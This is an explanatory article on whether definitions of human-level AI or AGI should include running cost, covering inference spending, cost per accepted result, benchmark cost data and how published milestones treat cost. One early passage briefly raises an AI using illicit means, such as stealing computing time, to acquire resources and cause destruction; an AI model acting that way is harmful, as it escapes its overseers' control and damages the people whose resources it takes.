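# Should the definition of human-level AI include what it costs to run?

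## What "human-level AI" means with and without a limit on cost

Human-level AI, now more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that can do roughly everything a human mind can do. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition of either term. They disagree, for example, about whether a machine that matches people only at enormous expense counts as human-level.

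AI Impacts (2014, last revised August 2022), a project that studies the future of AI, asked whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is "human-level", or whether it must also be as cheap as a human. It did not pick an answer, but it separated two meanings that it found in common use. In the first, capability at any cost, human-level AI can reproduce a human at any price and any speed. In the second, capability at human cost, it can replace a human, so it must cost no more than one and work in the same situations. A machine that did everything an office clerk does for ten billion dollars a year would meet the first definition, but if the clerk earns $50,000 a year, it would cost 200,000 times too much to meet the second.

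Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, wrote that a machine that matches humans at any cost could plausibly arrive years before one that does so at human cost, and should arguably be much less exciting economically. Yet people often imagine the two arriving together, apparently because they have never separated the ideas. Grace also objected to the phrase "human-level" because a machine's skills develop at different rates. By the time it picks up the last human skill, it will be far better than people at others, as computers already are at arithmetic. Grace left readers to decide whether the field needed new terms.

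AI Impacts thought the two meanings suited different questions. Capability at any cost matters for how people will respond to human-level AI, and for whether such a system would use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction. Capability at human cost matters for whether machines replace people in the labour market, whether the economy grows very fast, and whether legitimate AI development speeds up into an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. AI Impacts gave no reasons for this division, but they are easy to infer. An employer compares a machine's running cost with a wage, whereas the price of computing time does much less to restrain a machine that steals it.

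At the time, the gap between the two looked small. AI Impacts wrote that few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggested that the cost of a human-level system would soon fall to that of a human. But some applications did cost more, and an early system might also be much slower than a person, so AI Impacts doubted that anyone could infer much about the delay, even if hardware kept getting cheaper at a regular rate. The estimate is now of historical interest. It also relied on applications that already existed, which are weak evidence about a general system that nobody had built.

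### Training cost, inference cost and tokens

Whether the first human-level system is cheap or expensive depends a good deal on how its developer divides computing power between training and inference. Training cost is the cost of producing the model, and inference cost is the cost of running the finished model on a task. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but each use adds a new inference cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) presents an argument about how long the burden of inference costs will last, in which all sides accept this difference.

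For several years developers improved their models mainly by spending more on training. If that trend had continued, the first human-level systems would probably have cost much less than human labour, according to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), because the chips that train a model can afterwards run a vast number of copies of it (Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the number in the millions). Then developers found that they could also get better results by letting a model compute for longer on each task. With a hundred times as much computation per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once, and each further tenfold increase may multiply the cost of using the system by up to ten. The essay therefore allows for an initial period in which human-level systems exist but cost more than the equivalent human labour. During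 that period researchers could study the systems, and world leaders could watch demonstrations, before the systems had transformed anything.

Developers usually sell inference by the token, a small unit of text or other data that the model reads or writes. OpenAI's rate card for business customers lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million cached input tokens (material the system has recently processed and kept), and $50 per million output tokens. A job with a million fresh input tokens, five million cached ones and 300,000 output tokens therefore costs $30. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

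The customer can also choose how much reasoning the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists five settings for reasoning effort, from low to max. A higher setting doesn't change the price per token, but the model may generate many more tokens. If the same job took 1.5 million output tokens at a higher setting, the bill would be $90.

### Performance as a curve

A customer can get better results from the same model by paying for it to work longer or to try again. The effect of trying again is easier to calculate. If each attempt costs *c* dollars and independently succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* attempts cost *nc* dollars, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 5%, ten attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success, and fifty give about 92%.

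METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, describes an extreme case in a review of capability metrics. AlphaCode, an early program-writing system, solved almost none of its problems on the first try, over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. But somebody has to recognise the good attempt. Without an automatic check, the common ways of picking the best one improve little beyond several hundred attempts.

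In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested longer work and repeated submissions together. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance, on five sets of test problems in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The models could submit multiple answers. In half of the runs they received feedback after each submission on whether it was right (or, on the medical test, a partial score), and in the other half they received no feedback. Repeated submission raised scores on all five tests. The runs with feedback probably overstate the models' abilities a little, since a customer rarely has an answer key, although software often comes with tests that serve the same purpose.

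Larger token budgets improved performance more on some tasks than on others. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on software engineering by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps when the model can check its own work, for instance by running code, but does little when feedback is weak or absent.

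Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found a similar pattern inside one model. TasteVal measures how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and learns from the results. Claude Opus 5.0 did better as its reasoning effort rose from low to medium to max. Making it reason even longer between experiments raised the total cost by 53% and made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with experimental computing time, but the uncertainty range (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

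A model therefore has a curve of performance against spending, and a published score is one point on it. On TasteVal, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost an average of $282 per run, while the human experts cost $9,123. Even so, the model needed less than half the experimental computing time of the best human attempts to get equally far. This is good evidence about capability at human cost on seven fairly tidy research tasks (the model refused to do an eighth). It doesn't show what the model could have done with the other $8,800, which is the part of the curve the any-cost question is about.

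Human performance can also be plotted against cost, and METR usually draws the curve for AI agents (models that work through many steps with tools) as flattening sooner than the human one. In a separate study, METR (2026) looked for the point where the two curves cross in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors and a speculative estimate by a language model, METR put the cost of each further 1% speedup by people at very roughly $2,500. It then spent more than $10,000 running agents on the same problem and estimated that their curves crossed the human line somewhere between $0 and $3,000. Agents give more speedup per dollar than people only below that crossing point. So even for one model on one problem, whether AI is cheaper than a person depends on how much improvement the buyer wants.

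*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares long working sessions with the crude alternative of starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. The gain from starting afresh can be calculated exactly. If one side keeps the best of *n* independent attempts and the other keeps the best of *m*, the top attempt among all *n* + *m* is equally likely to be any of them, so the first side wins with odds of *n* to *m*. Odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so starting afresh gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in spending, whatever the task.

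Several of the four agents that Liu and colleagues tested beat this rate early on. By the time they approached 100 million tokens, all four had fallen below it in the pooled results, though they were still improving. The strongest human contestants in a programming competition kept improving for days and overtook the agents. The researchers measured this comparison in hours, not dollars, so it is better evidence of how people improve over time than of the price at which they overtake the agents.

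Longer jobs require a model to go further along its curve. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, a billion tokens cost $1,000 if they are all cached input and $50,000 if they are all output. A 40-hour week of human labour costs $6,000 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed in its NanoGPT study. A week-long job could therefore be either cheaper or more expensive to give to a model than to a person, even when the model can certainly do it.

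### Which date comes first

A graph for a single task can plot quality on the vertical axis against spending on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks the quality that a competent person achieves, and a vertical line marks what that person charges. Each new model adds a curve. Capability at any cost arrives when a curve first reaches the horizontal line, however far to the right. Capability at human cost arrives when a curve first reaches the horizontal line without going past the vertical line. Any curve that meets the second condition also meets the first, so the any-cost date is either earlier than the human-cost date or the same. The time between the two dates is the cost lag.

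This ordering holds only if both definitions cover the same tasks and set the same standard of quality. An any-cost forecast for every human job may well give a later date than a human-cost forecast for office work, without contradicting it. Surveys use definitions that differ in this way. The ordering still holds if no one sees the expensive version. Perhaps no one wants to spend ten billion dollars to find out whether it is possible, and the first public demonstration is cheap enough to meet both definitions at once.

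With many tasks, the overall lag can be shorter than the lag for a single task, because skills develop unevenly, as Grace observed, and so do costs. Suppose machines can first do task A in year 1, at a hundred times the human price, and match the human price only in year 5. They can't do task B until year 4, but it immediately costs no more than the human price. Machines can then do both tasks in year 4 if cost is ignored, and at human cost in year 5. The overall lag is one year, although the lag for task A alone is four.

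None of this settles which date should count as the arrival of "human-level AI", or how far apart the dates will be. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but warns that the decline might slow. At that pace, the ten-billion-dollar machine would cost $100,000 after five to seven years. Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that such machines are uncommon, because today's agents mostly either do a task more cheaply than a person or cannot do it at all. By contrast, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), took METR's figures as moderate evidence of a widening gap between what agents can do in principle and what is worth paying for.

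## What a "cheaper than a human" condition has to specify

The phrase "cheaper than a human" doesn't specify which human, which of the machine's costs count, or how much work the machine must do at that price. The same system can pass or fail on the same day depending on the answers. Because performance is a curve, anyone who applies the condition must first reduce the curve to a number.

### Fixing the budget or fixing the score

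METR's review of capability metrics describes two ways to account for spending when measuring an agent's performance. An evaluator can pick a budget and report the score the agent reaches with it (*score at fixed expenditure*), or pick a target score and report the smallest budget that gets the agent there (*expenditure at fixed score*).

Suppose a person scores 80 points for $240. Score at fixed expenditure, with a $240 budget, directly tests capability at human cost, and the agent passes if it scores at least 80. Expenditure at fixed score, with a target of 80, measures how much the agent spends to reach that score. Any finite sum shows capability at any cost, and comparing that sum with $240 also tests capability at human cost. METR's version of this comparison divides the human's expenditure by the agent's, which is the inverse of the cost ratio.

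The two metrics can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose system A scores 75 for $240 and 80 for $300, while system B scores 78 for $240 but never exceeds 79 at any cost. B scores higher at the human's budget of $240, but only A meets the any-cost definition.

Some agents' scores keep rising with spending up to the largest budget an evaluator can afford. Evaluators often report the score at the point where further spending adds little, but METR points out that no such score exists if the curve keeps rising. An agent that fails a test while still improving might pass with a larger budget. A test can therefore prove that a system meets the any-cost definition, but failing it proves very little. Capability at human cost is easier to rule out because the test stops at a fixed sum.

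Other curves level off below the human score, which makes the cost of reaching it infinite, however cheap computing becomes. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives an example from GPT-5, which later models have since overtaken. Over 32 runs on a set of hard mathematics problems, the share that GPT-5 had solved at least once grew more and more slowly and seemed to be heading for a ceiling below 50%. METR sees some reason to believe that new models typically reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached however much was spent. Where that happens, the cost of a task drops in a single step from infinity to an ordinary sum, which may already be below the human price.

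### The cost per accepted result

Many tasks have no score, only a pass or a fail, and the buyer can try again after a failure. Suppose each attempt costs *c* to run and *v* to check, and passes with probability *p*. Call the expected total cost of getting one good result *T*. The buyer always pays *c* + *v* for the first attempt. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the buyer is back at the start, with the same expected cost *T* still to come. So *T* = *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*T*, which rearranges to

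*T* = (*c* + *v*) / *p*.

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) proposed the same measure without the checking cost. They compared it with the pay of a qualified expert, whom they assumed to be almost always right. If the model never succeeds, *p* is zero and the cost is infinite, as it is for a score the model can't reach.

An expert who charges $120 an hour does a job in two hours, for $240. An AI run on the same job costs $40, the expert needs half an hour ($60) to check each result, and half of the results pass. Each accepted result costs an average of ($40 + $60) / 0.5 = $200, so the AI is cheaper. If only a quarter pass, each accepted result costs $400. The break-even success rate is about 42%. A comparison that ignored failures and checking would put the AI's cost at $40 in both cases.

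A buyer might give up after one failure and hire the expert. At a 25% success rate, that costs $100 + 0.75 × $240 = $280 on average, which is less than $400 but still more than the $240 for hiring the expert at the start. Stopping after one failure doesn't change whether the AI is cheaper than the expert. If the expert costs *H*, one try saves money only when *c* + *v* is less than *pH*, which is the same condition as (*c* + *v*) / *p* being less than *H*.

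Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) made this calculation for real work in *GDPval*, a paper on OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. Across the 220 tasks compared, experts took 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at their occupations' median wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, or $86. An attempt succeeded if a reviewer preferred it to the human expert's work.

| Model | Success rate | Times cheaper than the expert, run cost only | Times cheaper with checking and retries |
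|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o is thousands of times cheaper than the expert if only the model's run is counted, but nearly twice as expensive once the reviewer's time is included. Both it and GPT-5 are old now, but they show that review is the cost that matters. A GPT-5 run cost less than a dollar, so almost all of the total cost was the reviewer's time.

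The result also depends on what counts as acceptable. Beating an experienced professional is a strict standard. Other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing attempts "acceptable but subpar", and they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If only those had counted as failures, GPT-5 would have succeeded about 82% of the time and been roughly 3.4 times cheaper than the expert. Automatic tests, on the other hand, can be too lenient. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than only on what an algorithm can check. In its NanoGPT study, METR thought that only about 70% of the best models' contributions were good enough to merge, which raises the cost of each usable one by over 40%.

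Humans fail too, and somebody often checks their work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out both facts. In the $240 example, an AI that succeeds one time in three costs $300 per accepted result, more than the expert. But if the expert's work also needs a $60 check and passes nine times in ten, the expert costs $333 per accepted result, more than the AI.

The formula assumes that every result that passes the check is good. If a share *e* of the accepted results are wrong, and each costs *d* to put right later, the AI's cost rises by *e* × *d*. In the example the AI is $40 cheaper, so if 5% of accepted results are wrong, it becomes more expensive than the human once an error costs more than $800 to put right. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applied similar reasoning to an experiment in which business consultants did a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities.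 Without AI they took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some training in prompting it, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculated that the AI was worth using only if someone could later undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs that another AI had drafted. When the reviewer assumed that 3% of drafts had errors, but the true rate was 30%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. When the assumed rate matched the true one, it let none through. This was a small experiment with one reviewing model, but it illustrates how a buyer can make *v* look small by trusting the machine too much.

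The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success each time. Suppose a model always succeeds on the easy half of its tasks and never on the hard half. Its average success rate is 50%, but retrying never helps. At the same prices as before, the formula gives a cost of $200 per task, when an easy task actually costs $100 and no amount of money is enough to complete a hard one.

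### Open problems in mathematics

*FrontierMath Erdős*, a September 2026 benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, shows how much these details can matter. It contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them partly because a human solution to any would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To succeed, an AI had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Five models each got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any. Its two solutions cost $218 and $247.

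Those figures leave out the 66 failures. At $300 for each of the 68 attempts, the two solutions cost about $10,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom also made many more attempts, some with larger budgets, and brought the total to five solved problems for over $220,000, or at least $44,000 each. The $218 is what a solution costs someone who already knows which problem can be solved, and it excludes the cost of finding that problem.

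The attempts were far from independent. GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while all 172 attempts at 56 other problems failed. Retrying seems to have helped with the remaining three problems, one of which it solved in two of four attempts and the other two in one of three attempts each. An average success rate across all the problems would accurately describe hardly any of them.

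Checking, by contrast, was almost perfectly reliable and cost next to nothing. But that reliability required the AI to write its proofs in Lean, which can make them much longer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. In the formula, a lower *v* can therefore mean a higher *c*.

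It is hard to say whether any of this was cheaper than a human. Ten thousand dollars buys 67 hours at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for NanoGPT contributors, but no mathematician had solved these problems, so there was no human cost to compare with. The failures are also weak evidence of what AI can do when cost is no limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

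### Seven choices that can reverse the verdict

In the two-hour job example, the AI costs $200 and the expert costs $240. Each row of this table changes one assumption, and each change makes the AI more expensive than the expert.

| What the condition must specify | Changed assumption | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose wage | The expert earns $60 an hour, not $120 | $140 | $120 |
| Whether training counts | $1 billion of training, spread over 10 million accepted results | $300 | $240 |
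| Whether failures and checking count | They do, and only 25% of results pass | $400 | $240 |
| How fast the work must be | The deadline forces the buyer to start four runs at once | $273 | $240 |
| How many copies must be available | Demand from other users raises the cost of a run to $70 | $260 | $240 |
| List price or true cost | The supplier charges $40 for a run that costs it $80 | $280 | $240 |
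| Wages before or after AI competes | Competition from AI cuts the expert's wage to $70 an hour | $150 | $140 |

The condition has to specify whose wage the AI's cost is compared with. A lower wage makes the human cheaper, but it also makes checking the AI's work cheaper, which partly offsets the difference. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), an economic model of automation, has a firm use AI when the computing costs less than the pay for the hours it saves after checking. In the example, the AI saves two hours of work but needs an hour of checking per accepted result (two attempts, half an hour each). The computing costs $80, so the AI is cheaper only if the expert earns more than $80 an hour. That is true at METR's $150 but not at GDPval's average of about $54, though Patwardhan and colleagues think median wages probably understate what their experienced experts would charge. The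 wage hardly matters in GDPval's own comparison, because nearly all of GPT-5's cost was the reviewer's wage. Even at a tenth of the pay, GPT-5 would still have been about 1.5 times cheaper.

Where computing is most of the cost, whether AI is cheaper than a human can depend on the country. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that by 2030 a customer-service case resolved by generative AI will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. The same system could still be cheaper than an agent in a rich country. Gartner's announcement gives reasons but no calculation, so the figure deserves caution. The prediction can be consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given capability is falling fast, because Gartner expects companies to use AI for harder cases that take more tokens.

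The condition also has to specify the human's level of skill. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, base their model on the assumption that pay rises with skill at least as fast as the cost of AI does. If so, a machine that can do the work of both a clerk and a surgeon may be cheaper than the surgeon long before it is cheaper than the clerk. A test designer can also set wages aside and use what the human participants received for taking part, as the ARC Prize did.

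**Whether training counts.** Banerjee and Singh divide the training cost by the number of times an organisation deploys the system. In the example, the AI saves $40 on each accepted result, so after a $1 billion training run it must produce more than 25 million of them to be cheaper overall.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated the size of this effect for computer vision tasks, such as inspecting images. When each firm had to develop its own system, the tasks worth automating accounted for only about 11% of the pay for all such tasks. That share rose sharply when one service could spread the development cost over the whole economy. They also found that it is often cheapest for AI to do part of a task and a person the rest, because the last improvements in accuracy cost the most. A condition that requires the machine to do the whole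 task leaves out those savings.

A model's training cost is irrelevant to someone deciding whether to use it once it exists, because the money has already been spent. It matters to someone asking whether the model was worth building. If the developer's price already includes a share of the training cost, adding it again would count that share twice.

**List price or true cost.** OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom tested it, so they used those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At those prices, GPT-6 Astra solved a third problem within the $300 limit. Its actual prices were about twice as high, which put the solution at $405, so they removed it from the score even though the model and its proof hadn't changed.

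A list price can also be lower than the cost of supplying the service. Gartner expects AI vendors to stop subsidising growth and start seeking profits, which would raise prices without any change in the technology. If the list price is instead well above the running cost, the developer can use its own model for less than customers pay. The model might then cost no more than a human when the developer uses it for its own research, but still cost customers more than a human would.

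**Speed.** The cost per accepted result applies only if the buyer can wait for one attempt to fail before starting the next. If the deadline is too short for that, the buyer must start several at once and pay for all of them. In the example, four runs cost $160, and checking them in turn until one passes adds $112.50 on average. All four fail one time in sixteen. In the mathematics attempts, GPT-6 Astra's second solution to one problem took 84 hours, so it would have counted as a failure under the benchmark's 72-hour limit, even with an unlimited budget.

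The condition has to specify **how many copies** must be available at the stated price, because a single cheap machine replaces very few people. If we want to use the condition to learn about the labour market, as AI Impacts suggested, it should use the price at which millions of copies are available. That price may be higher than today's. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, all firms buy from the same supply of computing power, so more demand from some firms raises the cost for the rest, and fewer tasks are then worth giving to AI. AI may therefore meet the cost condition for the first firm to automate but not for the economy as a whole.

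**Wages before or after AI competes.** The condition has to specify which wages it uses, because widespread use of AI may change wages as well as the price of computing. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as capital that can partly replace workers. Wages fall if AI replaces workers perfectly, but they can rise if it replaces them only in part and makes the rest of their work more productive. In that case, the model predicts a fall only if AI replaces labour more easily than existing estimates suggest. Those estimates predate any machine that can do everything people do, so they are a weak guide to human-level AI, which is much closer to a perfect replacement.

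If wages do fall, a system could meet the condition, push wages down, and then no longer meet it, even though its performance and cost haven't changed. A definition can prevent this by using wages from a year before AI began to compete for the work. The milestone would then have a stable date, but employers would still base hiring decisions on current wages.

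## Milestone definitions that include cost and those that leave it out

Most published milestones settle only a few of these choices. The best-known one with a cost condition comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which ask AI researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The questionnaire defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The wording goes back to the first survey, in 2016. The paper on that survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), justified mentioning cost on the grounds that AI would have profound social consequences if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively than people.

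The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is stricter than capability at human cost, because a machine that only equalled people in quality and price wouldn't qualify. It must be better and cheaper on every task, so it has to undercut the lowest-paid people in each kind of work, as well as highly paid workers such as surgeons. It must also be unaided, which arguably rules out a machine that needs a human reviewer, as GPT-5 did in OpenAI's GDPval test. An HLMI would therefore have to check its own work or be reliable enough not to need checking.

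The questionnaire told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". These instructions exclude law, habit and customers' preferences, but not cost. If machines could do a notary's work better for a tenth of the fee, that work would count towards HLMI even if the law still required a human notary. If the machines cost ten times the fee, the work wouldn't count, even if the government had replaced every notary with a machine.

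A milestone can count as feasible before anyone has built the machine. For narrower milestones in the survey, such as folding laundry, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year if it chose to. This sets no limit on running costs. But for HLMI, a respondent has to guess the running cost of a machine that may not exist, and nobody can check the guess until someone builds it.

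The same surveys include a question about the "full automation of labour", defined as the point when developers could build machines to do every occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers". The cost condition is the same as for HLMI, yet the respondents' median date was 2116 for full automation and 2047 for HLMI, so something other than cost must explain the difference. Grace and colleagues don't know what does. One of their guesses is that some respondents took full automation to require adoption, despite being instructed not to. If respondents overlooked that instruction, some may also have overlooked the words "more cheaply".

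The original definition of HLMI did not include cost. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined an HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts kept the name but changed "most" to "every" and "at least as well" to "better", and added the cost condition.

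### The superhuman coder and its successors

AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, used a milestone called the "superhuman coder", which has a much more exact cost condition. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined it in *Timelines Forecast*, a supporting document. An AI company has a superhuman coder if 5% of its computing budget is enough to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding involved in AI research at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. The agents don't have to come up with the experiments or decide which ones matter most.

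This condition fixes the speed and the number of copies. It counts only what the developer spends on running the agents, so neither training costs nor list prices matter. It also limits what the agents' work can cost. If a company with 1,000 research engineers spends $10 billion a year on computing, five per cent of that is $500 million a year, or about $57,000 an hour. Split among 30,000 agents running at once, that allows at most $1.90 an hour for each. Each agent does in an hour what would take the best engineer 30 hours, so the company can spend only about six cents on work that takes its best engineer an hour.

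Lifland and Jurkovic also described the milestone as doing tasks 30 times faster and 30 times more cheaply than the best human researchers. That is a far looser standard for this company, because if its best engineer earns $500 an hour, six cents is about 8,000 times cheaper.

The limit also depends on facts about the company that have nothing to do with the AI. If the company hired another 1,000 engineers, the limit would halve to about three cents, and a system that used to qualify might no longer do so. If the company doubled its computing budget instead, the limit would double.

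The forecast includes capability at human cost as an earlier stage. Lifland and Jurkovic borrowed METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that an AI completes with a stated success rate. They added a rule that the AI must finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a human. The rule would not have changed METR's results, because METR's runs cost less than the human work would have. The forecast then adds time for AI to get from human cost and speed to the cost and speed required of the superhuman coder. Every stage in the forecast includes a cost requirement.

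The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since moved to milestones whose wording contains no such limits. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts an "Automated Coder", meaning full automation of coding, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also gives dates for "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the update's charts, "AGI" means TED-AI. A system could meet the TED-AI definition even if running a single copy took all of a company's chips.

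Cost still matters for the Automated Coder, but only relative to the value of the work. By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project was defining this milestone as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Suppose the engineers cost $500 million a year and, without AI, would produce work worth $2 billion. The AI costs $3 billion a year and, without the engineers, would produce work worth $5 billion. The company would be $1.5 billion ahead with only the engineers and $2 billion ahead with only the AI, so it would give up the engineers even though the AI costs six times as much.

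### Definitions without a cost condition

The term AGI did not originally refer to cost either. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology. Gubrud used it for systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed" and are usable wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can.

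Morris and colleagues proposed five levels of their own, based on how a system compares with adults who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
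| Superhuman | Better than every human |

"Levels of AGI" says that its "Competent AGI" level comes closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI. The paper's levels don't depend on what a system costs to run.

"Levels of AGI" proposes judging a system by its potential and not its deployment. It argues that requiring AI to have replaced a certain amount of labour would make the definition depend on legal, social, ethical and safety obstacles that aren't technical, whereas requiring AI to be *capable* of replacing labour would not. This resembles the "feasibility, not adoption" instruction in the AI Impacts surveys. Running cost isn't on the paper's list of obstacles, and it is unclear whether it should be. If a machine can do a worker's job but costs a thousand times the worker's wage, hardly any employer could use it to replace the worker. So "capable of replacing labour" can mean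 capable at any cost or capable at the cost of a human worker.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves out economics. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and gives each a weight of 10%. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. The paper describes its standard as human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and warns that the standard doesn't directly predict automation.

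But one of the ten abilities is speed, which includes how fast a system reads, writes, does simple arithmetic and reacts. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got three points out of ten for it. A system that did everything else perfectly but took a week to read a page would score below 100%. This makes the definition narrower than the any-cost meaning that AI Impacts described, which sets no limit on speed. A developer can get some speed by paying for faster chips to run the same model, though. GPT-5's 57% is also only one point on its curve of performance against spending, because Hendrycks and colleagues tested it in its "Auto" mode, in which the system decides how long to reason.

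Some uses of the term HLMI have again dropped the cost condition. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announced the group's 2026 forecasting survey, used HLMI for AIs that are better than humans at every cognitive task. This definition leaves out physical work as well as cost. The median forecast for this version was 2030, compared with 2047 in the AI Impacts survey, but the two forecasts are for different milestones and come from different forecasters.

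Large companies mostly define AGI in similar terms. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) quotes Google's definition as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", while Microsoft describes AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks. Neither definition mentions money. The ARC Prize, a competition built around unfamiliar puzzles, also leaves money out of its definition, but it does include efficiency, in the sense of how efficiently a system learns new skills.

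### Economic definitions that don't settle the question

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" could mean that the systems do better work, or that an employer gets more for the same money. Critics of economic definitions object that such definitions mix these two claims. The only definite hint about cost is the word "economically", which describes the work rather than the systems.

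Morris and colleagues thought the charter's focus on economic value could serve as a measure but might miss parts of intelligence that have no clear price, such as artistic creativity. They matched the charter's definition to their "Exceptional AGI" level, which has no cost condition. In the same sentence they called it a threshold of labour replacement, and replacing labour would in practice depend on cost.

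*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions by what each counts as an achievement, and concludes that economic definitions cannot settle whether current systems qualify without evidence that AI is replacing labour. If a definition requires such evidence, cost matters even when the definition doesn't mention it, because employers consider cost when deciding whether to replace workers. One person did the classification and scoring, and nobody else has yet applied the method independently. But an unstated cost limit fits among the hidden assumptions the paper lists, which include which humans and tasks are meant, and under what conditions of access and effort.

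Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and measures it with an "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Vu Khan describe. An AI agent passes for a job if it does the work and the employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. AI counts as transformative when it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The test doesn't limit what the AI costs to run. Employers care about pay, but an employer might pay an ordinary salary while someone else paid a much larger computing bill. The test doesn't specify who has to cover the difference.

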